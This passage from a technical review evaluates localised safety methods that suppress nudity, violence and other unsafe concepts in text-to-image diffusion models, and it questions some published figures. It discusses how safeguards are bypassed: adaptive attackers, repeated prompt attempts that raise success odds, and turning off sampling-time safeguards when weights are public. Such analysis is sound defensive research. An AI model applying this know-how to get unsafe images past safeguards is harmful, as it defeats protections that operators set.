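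As with nudity, the choice of measure can reverse the result. Q16, a classifier that compares an image's CLIP embedding with learned descriptions of inappropriate content, flagged 13 per cent of the self-harm images made with SLD's maximum setting and 55 per cent of those made with EBSG. SLD looks far safer on this measure, but it kept self-harm out of most images by removing the subject altogether. The vision-language model classified 87 per cent of SLD's images as irrelevant and only 5 per cent as safe or partly unsafe.

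### The conflicting results for Disciplined Diffusion

Disciplined Diffusion has the highest removal rates of any localised method. It compares a prompt with a concept bank, then searches a provisional image for the unsafe region. Zhang and colleagues report that it removed 96.7 per cent of detected nudity on I2P, 99.5 and 98.4 per cent on two sets of SneakyPrompt prompts, and 99.7 per cent on NSFW-56k, a set of 56,000 sexually explicit prompts. Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with these figures.

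In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the bypass rate, the share of hostile prompts that still produced a final image Stable Diffusion's own safety classifier rated harmful. The rate ranged from 14 to 24 per cent. At the recommended threshold, it was 14 per cent on I2P, 17 on NSFW-56k, and 18 and 20 on the two SneakyPrompt sets.

Both results could be correct, because NudeNet detects recognisable body parts, while the safety classifier compares the embedding of the whole image with sexual concepts. The printed method's blur can remove the detail that NudeNet depends on and still leave an outline that the safety classifier would recognise as a naked body. If that happened, the 99 per cent figures overstate the protection. The bypass rate can't be converted into a reduction, because Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the unprotected model.

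The second conflict is in the full system's nudity removal rate on SneakyPrompt-N, which is 99.5 per cent in the main comparison and 92.8 per cent in the test of individual components. The share of nudity left is about 14 times as large in the component test. SneakyPrompt-N refers to natural-language prompts in the main comparison, but elsewhere the paper uses a similar abbreviation for the set with invented words. A mix-up of the two sets wouldn't explain the gap, because the main result for invented words is 98.4 per cent.

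The lower removal rate for Disciplined Diffusion alone, 92.8 per cent, fits the rest of the paper better than 99.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues combined the system with SLD or ESD, it removed between 94.8 and 98.2 per cent. Those rates are all higher than 92.8 per cent, as one would expect after adding a second safeguard. If the 99.5 per cent figure were right, the second safeguard would have made removal worse in every case.

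It is unclear why the version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5 per cent of nudity. About 99 per cent of prompts were flagged, so to account for the nudity that remained, the average unflagged prompt would have to produce about 34 times as much as a flagged one would without blocking. The CLIP scores, which measure the similarity between prompts and images, also suggest that this version blocked few images. It scored 21.38, almost the same as the unprotected model's 21.77, while a standard filter that blacks out unsafe images scored 19.01.

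The example images add to the doubt because they show newly clothed figures, but the published procedure can only blur. It is therefore unclear which system produced the removal rates, and whether the 99.5 per cent figure refers to people who were given clothes or people covered by a blurred patch. The retrieval stage may well be good at recognising hostile prompts, but the results for the complete system need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

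### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

All these tests use fixed prompts, which nobody rewrote after seeing how DAG, EBSG or Disciplined Diffusion responded. Li and colleagues made their Ring-A-Bell prompts for their experiment, but the technique they used doesn't take DAG into account. Zhang and colleagues present SneakyPrompt as a test against adaptive adversaries, but they used prompts released with earlier work that had been adapted to other filters.

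A high score on a fixed set of attack prompts developed against other systems shows that those attacks don't transfer well to the new one. This is useful because many people who misuse a service will copy prompts they find online. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguard would stop a determined person who can study it. Earlier research has repeatedly found that attackers who adapt can get past safeguards that performed well in fixed tests.

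An attacker who does not adapt to the defence can still improve the odds by trying more prompts. EBSG produced a fully nude image for 15.4 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. If ten such prompts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.846¹⁰, or about 81 per cent. At a failure rate of 1.4 per cent, as on UnlearnDiff, the chance is 13 per cent after ten prompts and 51 per cent after fifty. The number of attempts one account can make therefore matters to an operator, as well as the average safety rate.

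In an adaptive test, the attacker would get a set number of attempts against the complete system, with the gate, mask and correction all active, and the result would be how often at least one attempt succeeds. None of the results for DAG, EBSG, ASCG or Disciplined Diffusion come from such a test.

### Does an altered image reveal less than a refusal?

Zhang and colleagues argue that localised suppression makes it harder for users to adapt their prompts, because they no longer get a plain yes or no. They did not test this, and its truth depends on how visible the edit is.

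A blurred patch is easy to see and shows where the safeguard intervened, so it reveals at least as much as a refusal.

A natural-looking replacement reveals less than a refusal about whether the safeguard acted. The UnlearnDiff prompts aim at nudity, but the unprotected model still produced a safe or partly unsafe figure for 64.1 per cent of them. With EBSG the rate was 97.2 per cent. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that the safeguard acted on a particular prompt, and treats 97.2 per cent as the rate when it does act. After seeing a figure that isn't fully nude, the user should raise that chance only to 97.2/(97.2 + 64.1), or 60 per cent. A refusal would raise it to practically 100 per cent. This part of the argument is sound if the method replaces the content convincingly.

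But attackers usually want an unsafe image, and knowing whether a safeguard acted is only a means to getting one. Every returned image shows them how close the attempt came, which a refusal doesn't. Zhang and colleagues write that attackers learn from generated images and that even faint traces of unsafe content can guide them. A system that always returns an image gives them more of this feedback.

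These effects work against each other, so only an experiment can settle which is larger. The experiment would compare two versions of a service with the same detector, one that refuses and one that edits, and give the same attackers the same number of attempts against each. Until then, it is reasonable to hope that replacing content gives attackers less feedback, but doubtful that blurring it does.

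### Avoiding an output or removing the knowledge

A model may fail to produce nudity because it no longer contains the necessary information, or because something steers it away each time it generates an image. *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) treats these as different goals, and Kil and colleagues cite it to clarify that EBSG pursues the second. EBSG leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge remains and the method only keeps it out of the output.

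Following an approach from that work, Kil and colleagues added random noise during sampling to see whether it would bring nudity back while EBSG was active. They generated 24 images this way for each of the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and selected the one that NudeNet rated most unsafe. Only one of the 79 selected images was fully nude. The number was the same when they selected by CLIP similarity to the forbidden concept or to the original prompt. The safety rate stayed between 92.4 and 96.2 per cent.

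This is good evidence that EBSG doesn't depend on one exact sequence of denoising steps. However, the safeguard was running throughout, so this is still a test of avoidance. With EBSG switched off, the same weights produce the same results as the unprotected model, and about half the Ring-A-Bell images are fully nude. The disturbances were also random, so the test provides little evidence of how EBSG would perform against an attacker who chooses them with EBSG in mind.

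Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. MACE's rates of more than 99 per cent show that the edited model rarely produced detectable nudity for the tested prompts, but the model might still retain information about nudity that those prompts don't elicit.

Avoidance can be enough when a company runs the model on its own servers, since users can't switch the safeguard off. If anyone can download the weights, only removal would help against people who want unsafe images.

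Most localised methods work only if the model still represents the concept they suppress. DAG finds naked bodies because the denoiser's features distinguish them from clothed ones, and EBSG computes its correction from the noise the model predicts for phrases such as "naked body". If developers removed that representation, the attention maps and corrections would probably become unreliable. A developer who wants both concept removal and localised suppression would do better to pair an edited model with a separate detector, such as a classifier trained on labelled images, which doesn't depend on the denoiser's representation of the concept.

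## What suppression does to safe content

A safeguard can stop every unsafe image and still be of little use if it spoils too many safe ones. It may damage the safe parts of a partly unsafe image, permitted subjects that resemble the forbidden one, or images generated from harmless prompts.

### The rest of the picture

Lee and colleagues tested whether GLoCE, which uses a gate at each location to control whether it replaces a concept's features, can erase one person from an image while preserving another. For each person to be erased, they kept 150 prompts, such as "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", for which a face recogniser identified both people in the unprotected image with at least 99 per cent confidence. They counted the other person as preserved if the recogniser still identified that person correctly with at least 90 per cent confidence after the erasure.

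*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with SLD and with NLCE, the three-stage method it introduces. The table averages the results for three targets (Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton). UCE edits the model's weights, as MACE and ESD do.

| Method | Target still recognised (%) | Other person preserved (%) |
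|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | 0.7 | 95.1 |
| NLCE | 0.4 | 94.7 |
| SLD | 2.0 | 93.3 |
| MACE | 6.0 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 0.7 | 57.8 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 10.4 | 54.9 |
| ESD, whole denoiser | 0.4 | 25.6 |

SLD tests entries of the latent individually and has no map of the person, yet it comes within two percentage points of GLoCE, or about three images out of 150. Removing GLoCE's gate, however, cut the share of preserved people from 95 to 75 per cent when Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once.

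Suppression can change the rest of a picture even when a face stays recognisable. Shi and colleagues therefore masked out the target's face and compared the rest of the image with the unprotected version, using LPIPS, which measures visual difference from a neural network's features. NLCE changed the surroundings less than SLD did, and less than GLoCE did for two of the three targets. NLCE's first stage, which edits the text's keys and values without a mask, changed them least when used alone. Adding the two spatial stages removed more of the target's identity but changed the surroundings slightly more. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because the measurement masks only the face and so counts new hair or clothes on the target as a change to the surroundings.

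The benefit of a local method also depends on what else is in the picture. In Lee and colleagues' test with objects, ESD preserved the other object in 85 per cent of images when erasing "airplane" and 91 per cent when erasing "dog", compared with 95 and 92 per cent for GLoCE. The gap is far smaller than for celebrities, probably because two faces are much more alike than a dog and an unrelated object.

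Li and colleagues measured how well DAG's images follow partly harmful prompts. They put the words "Safe Generation:" in front of each sexual I2P prompt and had a vision-language model score the match between prompt and image. DAG ranked second among the methods tested, and they credit this to confining guidance to the detected region. The ranking is only weak evidence that DAG preserves backgrounds, because an image can match the prompt well even if the room in it has completely changed, and many of these prompts don't produce nudity in the first place.

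### Flowers, dogs and other near neighbours

Shi and colleagues also measured how erasing a concept affects permitted concepts that closely resemble it. They chose 34 flower types from the Oxford Flowers dataset and 94 breeds from Stanford Dogs that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw consistently. They used 25 images per class, from five prompt templates with five random seeds each. They erased one class at a time and used image classifiers to check whether the erased class was still recognisable and whether the other classes still looked right.

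Each cell gives the percentage of target images still recognised, followed by the percentage of other images still classified correctly.

| Method | Alpine sea holly | Camellia | Chesapeake Bay retriever | Bluetick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLCE | 0 / 82 | 12 / 84 | 16 / 79 | 0 / 76 |
| GLoCE | 32 / 79 | 92 / 79 | 84 / 74 | 28 / 74 |
| SLD | 0 / 82 | 16 / 72 | 0 / 57 | 8 / 67 |
| RECE | 0 / 65 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 61 | 0 / 73 |
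| MACE | 4 / 59 | 4 / 54 | 0 / 43 | 0 / 46 |

GLoCE leaves the camellia recognisable in 23 of 25 images and still spoils a fifth of the other flowers. Its strict gate probably explains why the camellia survives, since a camellia may score no higher than a peony. GLoCE did much better with celebrities. After it had erased 50 of them, the recogniser identified 88 per cent of images of 100 others, compared with 91 per cent for the unprotected model. Lee and colleagues had tuned it for that task, so better settings might also help with flowers and dogs.

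The losses may look worse than they are. The unprotected model scores exactly 100 per cent on every class, although the dog classifier is only 97.3 per cent accurate on real photographs. The researchers must have selected the images or measured accuracy relative to the original model. Either way, suppression can only lower the score, and a slight change in a petal may be enough for the classifier to put an image in a different class.

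When Shi and colleagues erased ten classes at once, MACE kept only 1.5 per cent of the remaining dogs and none of the remaining flowers. NLCE kept 92 per cent of both, more than when it erased a single class. The ten-class version of NLCE first checks which erased concepts the prompt mentions or resembles, and applies only the edits for those. Most prompts for other breeds therefore probably trigger no edit at all, which would explain the higher figure. Changing how strongly NLCE protects related concepts made no difference to the 92 per cent, which supports this explanation. The protection seems to come largely from the check on the prompt, which an indirect prompt could evade. NLCE also left the erased classes recognisable in about a quarter of images.

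### Why an accurate mask is not enough

Similar concepts share directions in the embedding space, so removing one concept's direction also removes part of the others. Suppose the first coordinate stands for what all hounds have in common and the second for the markings that distinguish breeds. Let a bluetick be (3, 1) and a beagle (3, −1). To erase the bluetick, a method subtracts from each embedding its component along (3, 1). The bluetick becomes (0, 0). The beagle's component along that direction is (2.4, 0.8), so the beagle becomes (0.6, −1.8) and loses four-fifths of its hound coordinate.

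Suppression can damage safe content even when the mask's outline is precise. An attention map for "bluetick" may well respond to any hound, as DAG's unadjusted probe for "nude person" responded to a cat. In a picture of a beagle, the mask can then follow the dog's outline perfectly while the edit inside it removes features that make the dog recognizable as a beagle.

NLCE tries to repair the damage by restoring the part of the removed component that lies along the directions of related concepts. If those concepts point along (1, 0), the beagle gets back (2.4, 0) and ends up at (3, −1.8), a hound with exaggerated markings. The bluetick gets back (3, 0), which is a hound of no particular breed. The erased concept tends to drift towards its neighbours. Shi and colleagues saw this with the alpine sea holly. The images still looked similar after erasure, but the classifier labelled them Mexican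 aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. A safeguard that erases nudity may similarly produce people in underwear, which some operators also forbid.

Returning related features did not weaken suppression in a test on 400 I2P prompts likely to produce explicit images. With the same detection threshold, NLCE left 81 exposed body parts without this repair and 67 with it at half strength.

The repair depends on finding the right neighbours, which NLCE takes from a large pool such as Wikipedia titles. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned names that only sound or look similar, including the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's and several people, and the erasure failed. Given "Chow (Dog Breed)", it found the Pomeranian and the Welsh corgi. Someone writing a list of unsafe concepts would need to clarify ambiguous words in the same way.

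*Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the same problem a "Concept Neighborhood gap" and proposes a method, LACE. Its three stages are nearly the same as NLCE's, including the reinforcement of neighbouring concepts, so LACE adds little independent support for the approach.

### Harmless prompts

To measure damage to ordinary requests, Kil and colleagues generated images from COCO captions and compared them with the unprotected model's images.

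| Method | FID from the original images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 0.268 |
| ESD | 4.91 | 0.260 |
| EBSG | 6.31 | 0.263 |
| SAFREE | 8.96 | 0.264 |
| UCE | 11.45 | 0.269 |
| SLD, maximum setting | 18.46 | 0.244 |

EBSG changes harmless images less than the other sampling-time methods do, but more than ESD, which edits the model's weights. Changing an image does not always damage it, though. UCE's images differ more from the originals than EBSG's do, yet they match the captions as well as the originals do.

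Li and colleagues found a different order with 1,000 COCO captions. Prompt-following is the vision-language model's score for how well the image matches its caption. The last column gives the number of body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from I2P's sexual prompts.

| Method | Prompt-following | FID from the original images | FID from real photographs | Nudity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
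| No safeguard | 0.70 | 0 | 58.0 | 1,070 |
| DAG | 0.72 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 86 |
| ESD | 0.63 | 50.6 | 58.0 | 63 |
| MACE | 0.59 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 56 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.54 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 10 |
| SalUn | 0.42 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 0 |

SalUn and AdvUnlearn both retrain the model. SalUn removed all detected nudity, but its prompt-following on harmless captions fell from 0.70 to 0.42, so many users would not get what they asked for. DAG left some nudity but kept prompt-following intact. Its score is slightly above the unprotected model's, but differences of 0.02 are probably noise.

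ESD has an FID of 4.91 in one paper and 50.6 in the other. FID depends on the number of images, among other things, so the two scores can't be compared. Even the ranking of methods is unreliable here, since ESD disturbs harmless images less than EBSG does in one test and twice as much as DAG does in the other. Li and colleagues used the version of ESD that retrains the whole denoiser, which may explain part of the difference.

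FID also depends on the choice of reference images. MACE's images are closer to real photographs than the unprotected model's, although they follow the captions less well. FID also doesn't measure whether each image matches its caption.

Averages can also hide severe damage to a few images. EBSG's average CLIP score is 0.263, which is 0.005 lower than the unprotected model's. That drop could come from a slight change in every image, or from 3 per cent of images falling to a score of 0.10 while the rest stayed the same (0.97 × 0.268 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.263).

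The settings for other kinds of harm degrade safe images more. In Kil and colleagues' ablation over seven I2P categories, EBSG lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 0.265 to 0.255, and the drop was two and a half times as large without the timing gate.

### Art, medicine and ordinary bodies

COCO captions describe things like parked motorcycles, chopped vegetables and a dog on a couch. Few are close to breaking a safety rule, so a good COCO score is little evidence that suppression leaves safe images of statues, anatomical drawings or people at a beach intact.

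A method can improve its nudity count by covering body parts that most operators would allow. In Lee and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 detections on I2P, of which 381 were armpits, bellies and feet. GLoCE reduced the total to 8, the best result in their comparison, and left one armpit, no bellies and two feet. More than half of that reduction came from these three body parts. A milder setting left 77 detections, including 28 feet and 20 armpits. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the strong setting makes images follow their prompts less well.

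The concept list explains much of this. GLoCE's targets for explicit content include "human body of woman", "human body of man" and "exposure of female skin", as well as nudity "in artistic style". It replaces them with "black modest clothes" and sets the gate's limit using only a man and a woman "in modest clothing". This set-up has no safeguard for images of swimmers, breastfeeding mothers or patients in medical illustrations. Li and colleagues also count nude marble statues among the figures DAG should remove. An art museum would consider that a false alarm, but a children's service might want the statues removed.

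EBSG makes these choices easier to inspect and edit because its lists consist of short phrases, which a language model drafted and the researchers lightly edited. The lists pair "revealing outfit" with "modest outfit". The list for illegal activity has a family for drugs and pills, which could affect a picture of a pharmacy. The gate for self-harm checks for phrases such as "crying despair", and one family covers depression and isolation, so an illustration for a mental-health leaflet might trigger it. Kil and colleagues advise checking a list for unsuitable substitutes and representation bias, and testing it on harmless prompts. For that test, prompts that come close to breaking the rule, like those in the OVERT benchmark, would be much more informative than COCO captions.

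Substitutes can also cause problems. To erase a celebrity, Lee and colleagues first replaced the target's features with those of "a person", but the recogniser still identified the target in 9.7 per cent of images. Using features from three other celebrities who are unlike the target reduced this to 1.2 per cent. They chose three because a single one might appear in the target's place. The three celebrities might reasonably object to this use of their features, particularly if the prompt puts the target in an embarrassing scene.

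On I2P's sexual prompts, DAG reduced detections of female chests by 94 per cent and of male chests by 65 per cent, a gap that also appears in its results on hostile prompts. SEGA reduced them by 90 and 44 per cent, and MACE by 96 and 89 per cent. An operator may want to treat female and male chests differently, but DAG's probe was meant to find any "nude person", so the gap looks more like a side effect than a deliberate choice.

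Body-part counts can't show whether a safeguard treats people differently by skin colour, age or disability. A developer could test for this by running the same harmless prompts many times, changing only the description of the person, and comparing how often the gate opens and how much of the picture changes. The example images and phrases would also need checking, because a family of pictures that mostly shows one group could make the mask more sensitive to that group.

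## Whether the methods carry over to newer image models

Most results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Researchers keep using it because anyone can download it, it makes an image in under three seconds on one graphics card, and they can compare new results with old ones. Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1, both from 2024, work differently in ways that affect every stage of localised suppression.

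The newer models also improve more on sexual prompts than on violent ones. Without any safeguard, the safety rate on the sexual prompts of I2P is 68 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 88 for SD3 and 92 for FLUX.1. For violence, the rates are 37, 38 and 47 per cent. Most published tests are about nudity, but on these prompts violence was already the bigger problem with the old model, and the gap is wider with the newer ones.

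### What has changed inside the models

DAG, EBSG and Concept Replacer all choose among the U-Net's coarse and fine attention maps. SD3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a transformer that divides the image into patches and keeps the same number of patches in every layer. Its attention maps therefore all have the same resolution, and a developer has to choose among layers instead.

In newer models, the prompt reaches the image by two routes. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) describes how T5, a large language model, supplies a vector for each token, while CLIP supplies one vector for the whole prompt. The CLIP vector helps set how strongly each layer scales and shifts its features. A filter that compares CLIP embeddings therefore checks only part of what the denoiser receives, and thresholds or directions learned from CLIP's token vectors don't apply to T5's. Replacing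 the tokens' contribution inside a mask, as Concept Replacer does, would also leave the whole-prompt vector's influence in place.

Flow matching changes what the network predicts. The noisy latent is now a straight mixture of the clean latent x₀ and noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Sampling runs from t = 1 to t = 0, and the network in effect predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀. Solving the first equation for x₀ and substituting gives

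v = (ε − z_t) / (1 − t)

If two descriptions lead to noise predictions that differ by Δ, their velocity predictions differ by Δ/(1 − t), which has the same direction but is twice as large at t = 0.5 and ten times as large at t = 0.9. EBSG's gate still works because it depends only on the angle between two such differences. Fixed limits on the size of a difference, such as SLD's threshold of 0.01, need new values. Checking a predicted image partway through generation remains easy, because z_t − t·v estimates the clean latent.

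Newer models also take fewer steps. SD3 and FLUX.1-dev, the version of FLUX.1 used in most of these tests, usually take 28, so a 10-step warm-up is more than a third of the run, compared with a fifth of a 50-step run. FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version, needs at most four steps, so it would finish the image before DAG's five-step warm-up ended.

### Locating a concept in joint attention

In the U-Net, image locations take information from the text, but the text vectors stay the same. In joint attention, image patches and text tokens form one sequence, and each patch or token can take information from all the others. Text and image have separate projections for queries, keys and values but share one softmax.

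Here is an invented attention matrix for two patches and two tokens. Each row adds up to one.

| | Torso | Wall | "nude" | "room" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Wall | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "nude" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "room" | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The block of the attention matrix with image rows and text columns serves the same purpose as the U-Net's cross-attention map. In its "nude" column, the value is 0.25 for the torso and 0.05 for the wall. These values depend partly on how much weight each image patch gives to other patches, so thresholds chosen for the U-Net don't carry over.

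The lower rows cause a bigger problem because text tokens absorb information from the image and change from layer to layer. A safeguard therefore can't encode "nude" once and compare it with the image in every layer. Adding the word to the prompt would put it in the sequence, but would also change the picture.

Helbling and colleagues get around this without any training by sending extra concept tokens through the network alongside the prompt. At each layer, the concept tokens receive information from the image patches and from one another, using the model's existing text projections. No information passes from the concept tokens to the patches or the prompt tokens, so the image stays the same.

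To make a map, it takes the dot product of the attention layer's output for each patch with its output for each concept, then applies a softmax over the concepts. Suppose the outputs are (2, 1) for the torso, (0, 1) for the wall, (1, 0) for "person" and (0, 1) for "background". The torso's dot products are 2 and 1, which become 0.73 for "person" and 0.27 for "background". The wall gets 0.27 for "person" and 0.73 for "background". The final map averages the results from the last 10 of the 18 layers of this type in FLUX.1.

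The researchers tested the maps on photographs with known outlines. The table gives the mean IoU, the overlap measure used earlier for region masks, as a percentage.

| Method | ImageNet, one main object | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention maps, FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
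| DINO, an image-only model | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

On ImageNet, the raw maps from FLUX.1 did worse than DAAM's maps from an older U-Net, so the image-to-text block alone seems a poor substitute for the old method. Comparing the layer's outputs instead does better than DAAM. The ImageNet score falls from 71.0 to 62.0 if the concepts can't exchange information.

Accuracy peaked at a middle noise level, around 500 on a scale of 1,000, which is encouraging for a safeguard because there is still time to change the image. *EraseAnything++* (2026), which trains FLUX.1 to avoid a concept, takes its attention maps even earlier, on the grounds that the image's meaning is most prominent then.

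But Helbling and colleagues knew in advance which object each photograph contained, and gave the method that object's name as a single word. In the single-object tests, they marked every patch whose score was above average, which, like Otsu's method, marks part of almost any picture. A safeguard would need a separate check for whether the image contains unsafe content at all, and a carefully chosen list of alternative concepts. For nudity, that list would probably have to include "clothing".

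### How EBSG performs on SD3 and FLUX.1

Kil and colleagues adapted EBSG to SD3 and FLUX.1-dev. They read the image-to-text block of joint attention on SD3 and built a probe on the transformer's image features for FLUX.1-dev. The gate and the push from an unsafe phrase to its safe counterpart work as before, but with velocity in place of noise.

The table gives average percentages. MJA is the set of prompts that rely on metaphor.

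| Test and model | Safety rate without safeguard | Safety rate with EBSG | Fully unsafe without safeguard | Fully unsafe with EBSG | Not relevant with EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.0 | 73.6 | 63.1 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| I2P, SD3 | 41.2 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 13.6 | 21.4 |
| I2P, FLUX.1-dev | 50.2 | 80.5 | 36.4 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| MJA, SD3 | 26.0 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| MJA, FLUX.1-dev | 36.8 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 15.5 | 5.0 |

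On I2P, EBSG's safety rate is 8.6 points lower on SD3 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 1.5 of those points come from fully unsafe images. The rest come from images that no longer show anything relevant, and SD3 produces many of these even without a safeguard. On these prompts, EBSG therefore prevents harmful images almost as well on SD3 as on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

On SD3, EBSG is much less effective against metaphorical prompts. Without a safeguard, SD3 produced a fully violent image for all 100 of MJA's violent prompts, and with EBSG it still did so for 72. On FLUX.1-dev, EBSG reduced the number from 98 to 20. The better probe may explain part of the gap, but the two tests also differ in model, resolution and settings. Kil and colleagues tested EBSG's parts separately only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

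Safeguards also rank differently on the older and newer models. SAFREE combined with Safe Denoiser, which steers sampling away from unsafe examples, raised the I2P safety rate by 23 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but by only 2 on SD3. SAFREE alone did slightly worse than the combination on the older model but better on SD3, where it gained 7 points. RECE, which edits the model's weights, gained 3 points on the older model and 10 on SD3, where it came second to EBSG but beat it for sexual content (96.7 to 93.3 per cent) and self-harm (51.7 to 46.7 per cent).

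On FLUX.1-dev, EBSG was compared only with the unprotected model, so the results show that it helps a great deal but not whether it helps more than other methods would. To save computing time, the team generated these images at 512 × 512 pixels, half the model's usual width and height.

### Settings need retuning

EBSG's correction scale ranges from 7.5 to 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the category, from 15 to 25 on SD3, and from 0.75 to 3 on FLUX.1-dev. Using the Stable Diffusion 1.4 setting for nudity on FLUX.1-dev would apply ten times the recommended strength. The scale is lower on FLUX.1-dev probably in part because the model takes the guidance scale as an input, so its predictions already include an amplified effect of the prompt.

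Settings also vary within a model. On FLUX.1-dev, the scale is 0.75 for self-harm and 2 for violence. For sexual content, the scale rises from 2 on I2P to 2.5 on MJA, and the gate's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An operator can't know whether the next prompt will be a metaphor, so they would have to settle on one value. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, sharing one configuration across categories made EBSG's result 7.6 points worse. Kil and colleagues did not repeat that test on the newer models, so the results there are probably somewhat better than an operator should expect.

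### Redirecting attention on FLUX.1

*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for FLUX.1-dev that needs no explicit region mask. The method adds one "eraser" token to the prompt's tokens. The token's key attracts the attention that image patches would otherwise give to the unwanted concept, and its value supplies something neutral. For example, Spiderman becomes a person, and a chain saw becomes a hammer.

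Training adjusts only the eraser's keys, one per layer, and a scale. It uses ten generated images of the concept and minimises

L = Σ (λ_e L_erase + λ_p L_pres) + λ_r L_rec

where the sum runs over the layers and each λ is a weight. L_erase is the attention that patches still give to the concept's own token. L_pres measures how much the attention to other tokens changes, and L_rec is the ordinary error in the predicted velocity.

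During training, the eraser has the same value as the concept, so moving attention to it doesn't have to change the picture. Suppose a patch gives "Spiderman" a weight of 0.40 and the token's value is 10, so it contributes 4. After training, the weights might be 0.02 for "Spiderman" and 0.38 for the eraser, which together still contribute 4 with the eraser's value at 10. In use, the eraser gets a neutral value, say 1, and the total drops to 0.58. A patch that gave "Spiderman" no weight barely changes, so the edit stays local at that layer.

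Across 25 characters, objects and celebrities, erased concepts could still be identified with 14 per cent accuracy. Some of the test prompts for characters and objects were indirect, such as "A masked hero scaling a wall". None of the concepts was unsafe content, and a cartoon character is a much better-defined target than violence. When part of an existing image was repainted, erasure was weaker if the repainted area covered less of the character, presumably because the rest remained visible.

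Other work on FLUX.1 edits or trains the model, but its application to safety is at an earlier stage. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports edits that take seconds and tests them on objects and styles. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) covers nudity among other concepts, but describes its FLUX results as preliminary.

### When users have the weights

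Anyone can obtain the weights of SD3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Their licences restrict how people may use them, but users can still turn off a safeguard. As with any sampling-time method, a user can leave out EBSG or the eraser token by running the standard sampling program. For MJA prompts on FLUX.1-dev, that would raise the share of fully unsafe images from 15.5 per cent back to 62.5 per cent. Kil and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could use the same localisation techniques to amplify harmful content.

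A safeguard built into the weights is harder to remove, but further training can undo it. Earlier research on U-Net models found that even training on unrelated images sometimes brought erased concepts back. Schechter and colleagues saw less of this on FLUX.1, both with their own method and with the methods they compared it with. Their eraser also kept working on further-trained versions of the model, with an accuracy of 19 per cent for ten concepts, against 20 per cent for the same concepts on the original model. This is useful to a company that adapts FLUX.1 to its own style and wants to keep its safeguards. It is little evidence that the eraser would withstand someone deliberately training the model on the forbidden content.

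Even a permanent edit protects only the edited copy. The original weights of SD3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev are already public, so a determined user can go back to them. A developer could avoid this only by removing the unsafe content before the first release.

A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't face this problem. Kil and colleagues recommend using EBSG alongside a prompt filter and a review of finished images. The main practical obstacle on those servers is computation, because each of EBSG's extra denoiser passes takes more of it on a larger model.
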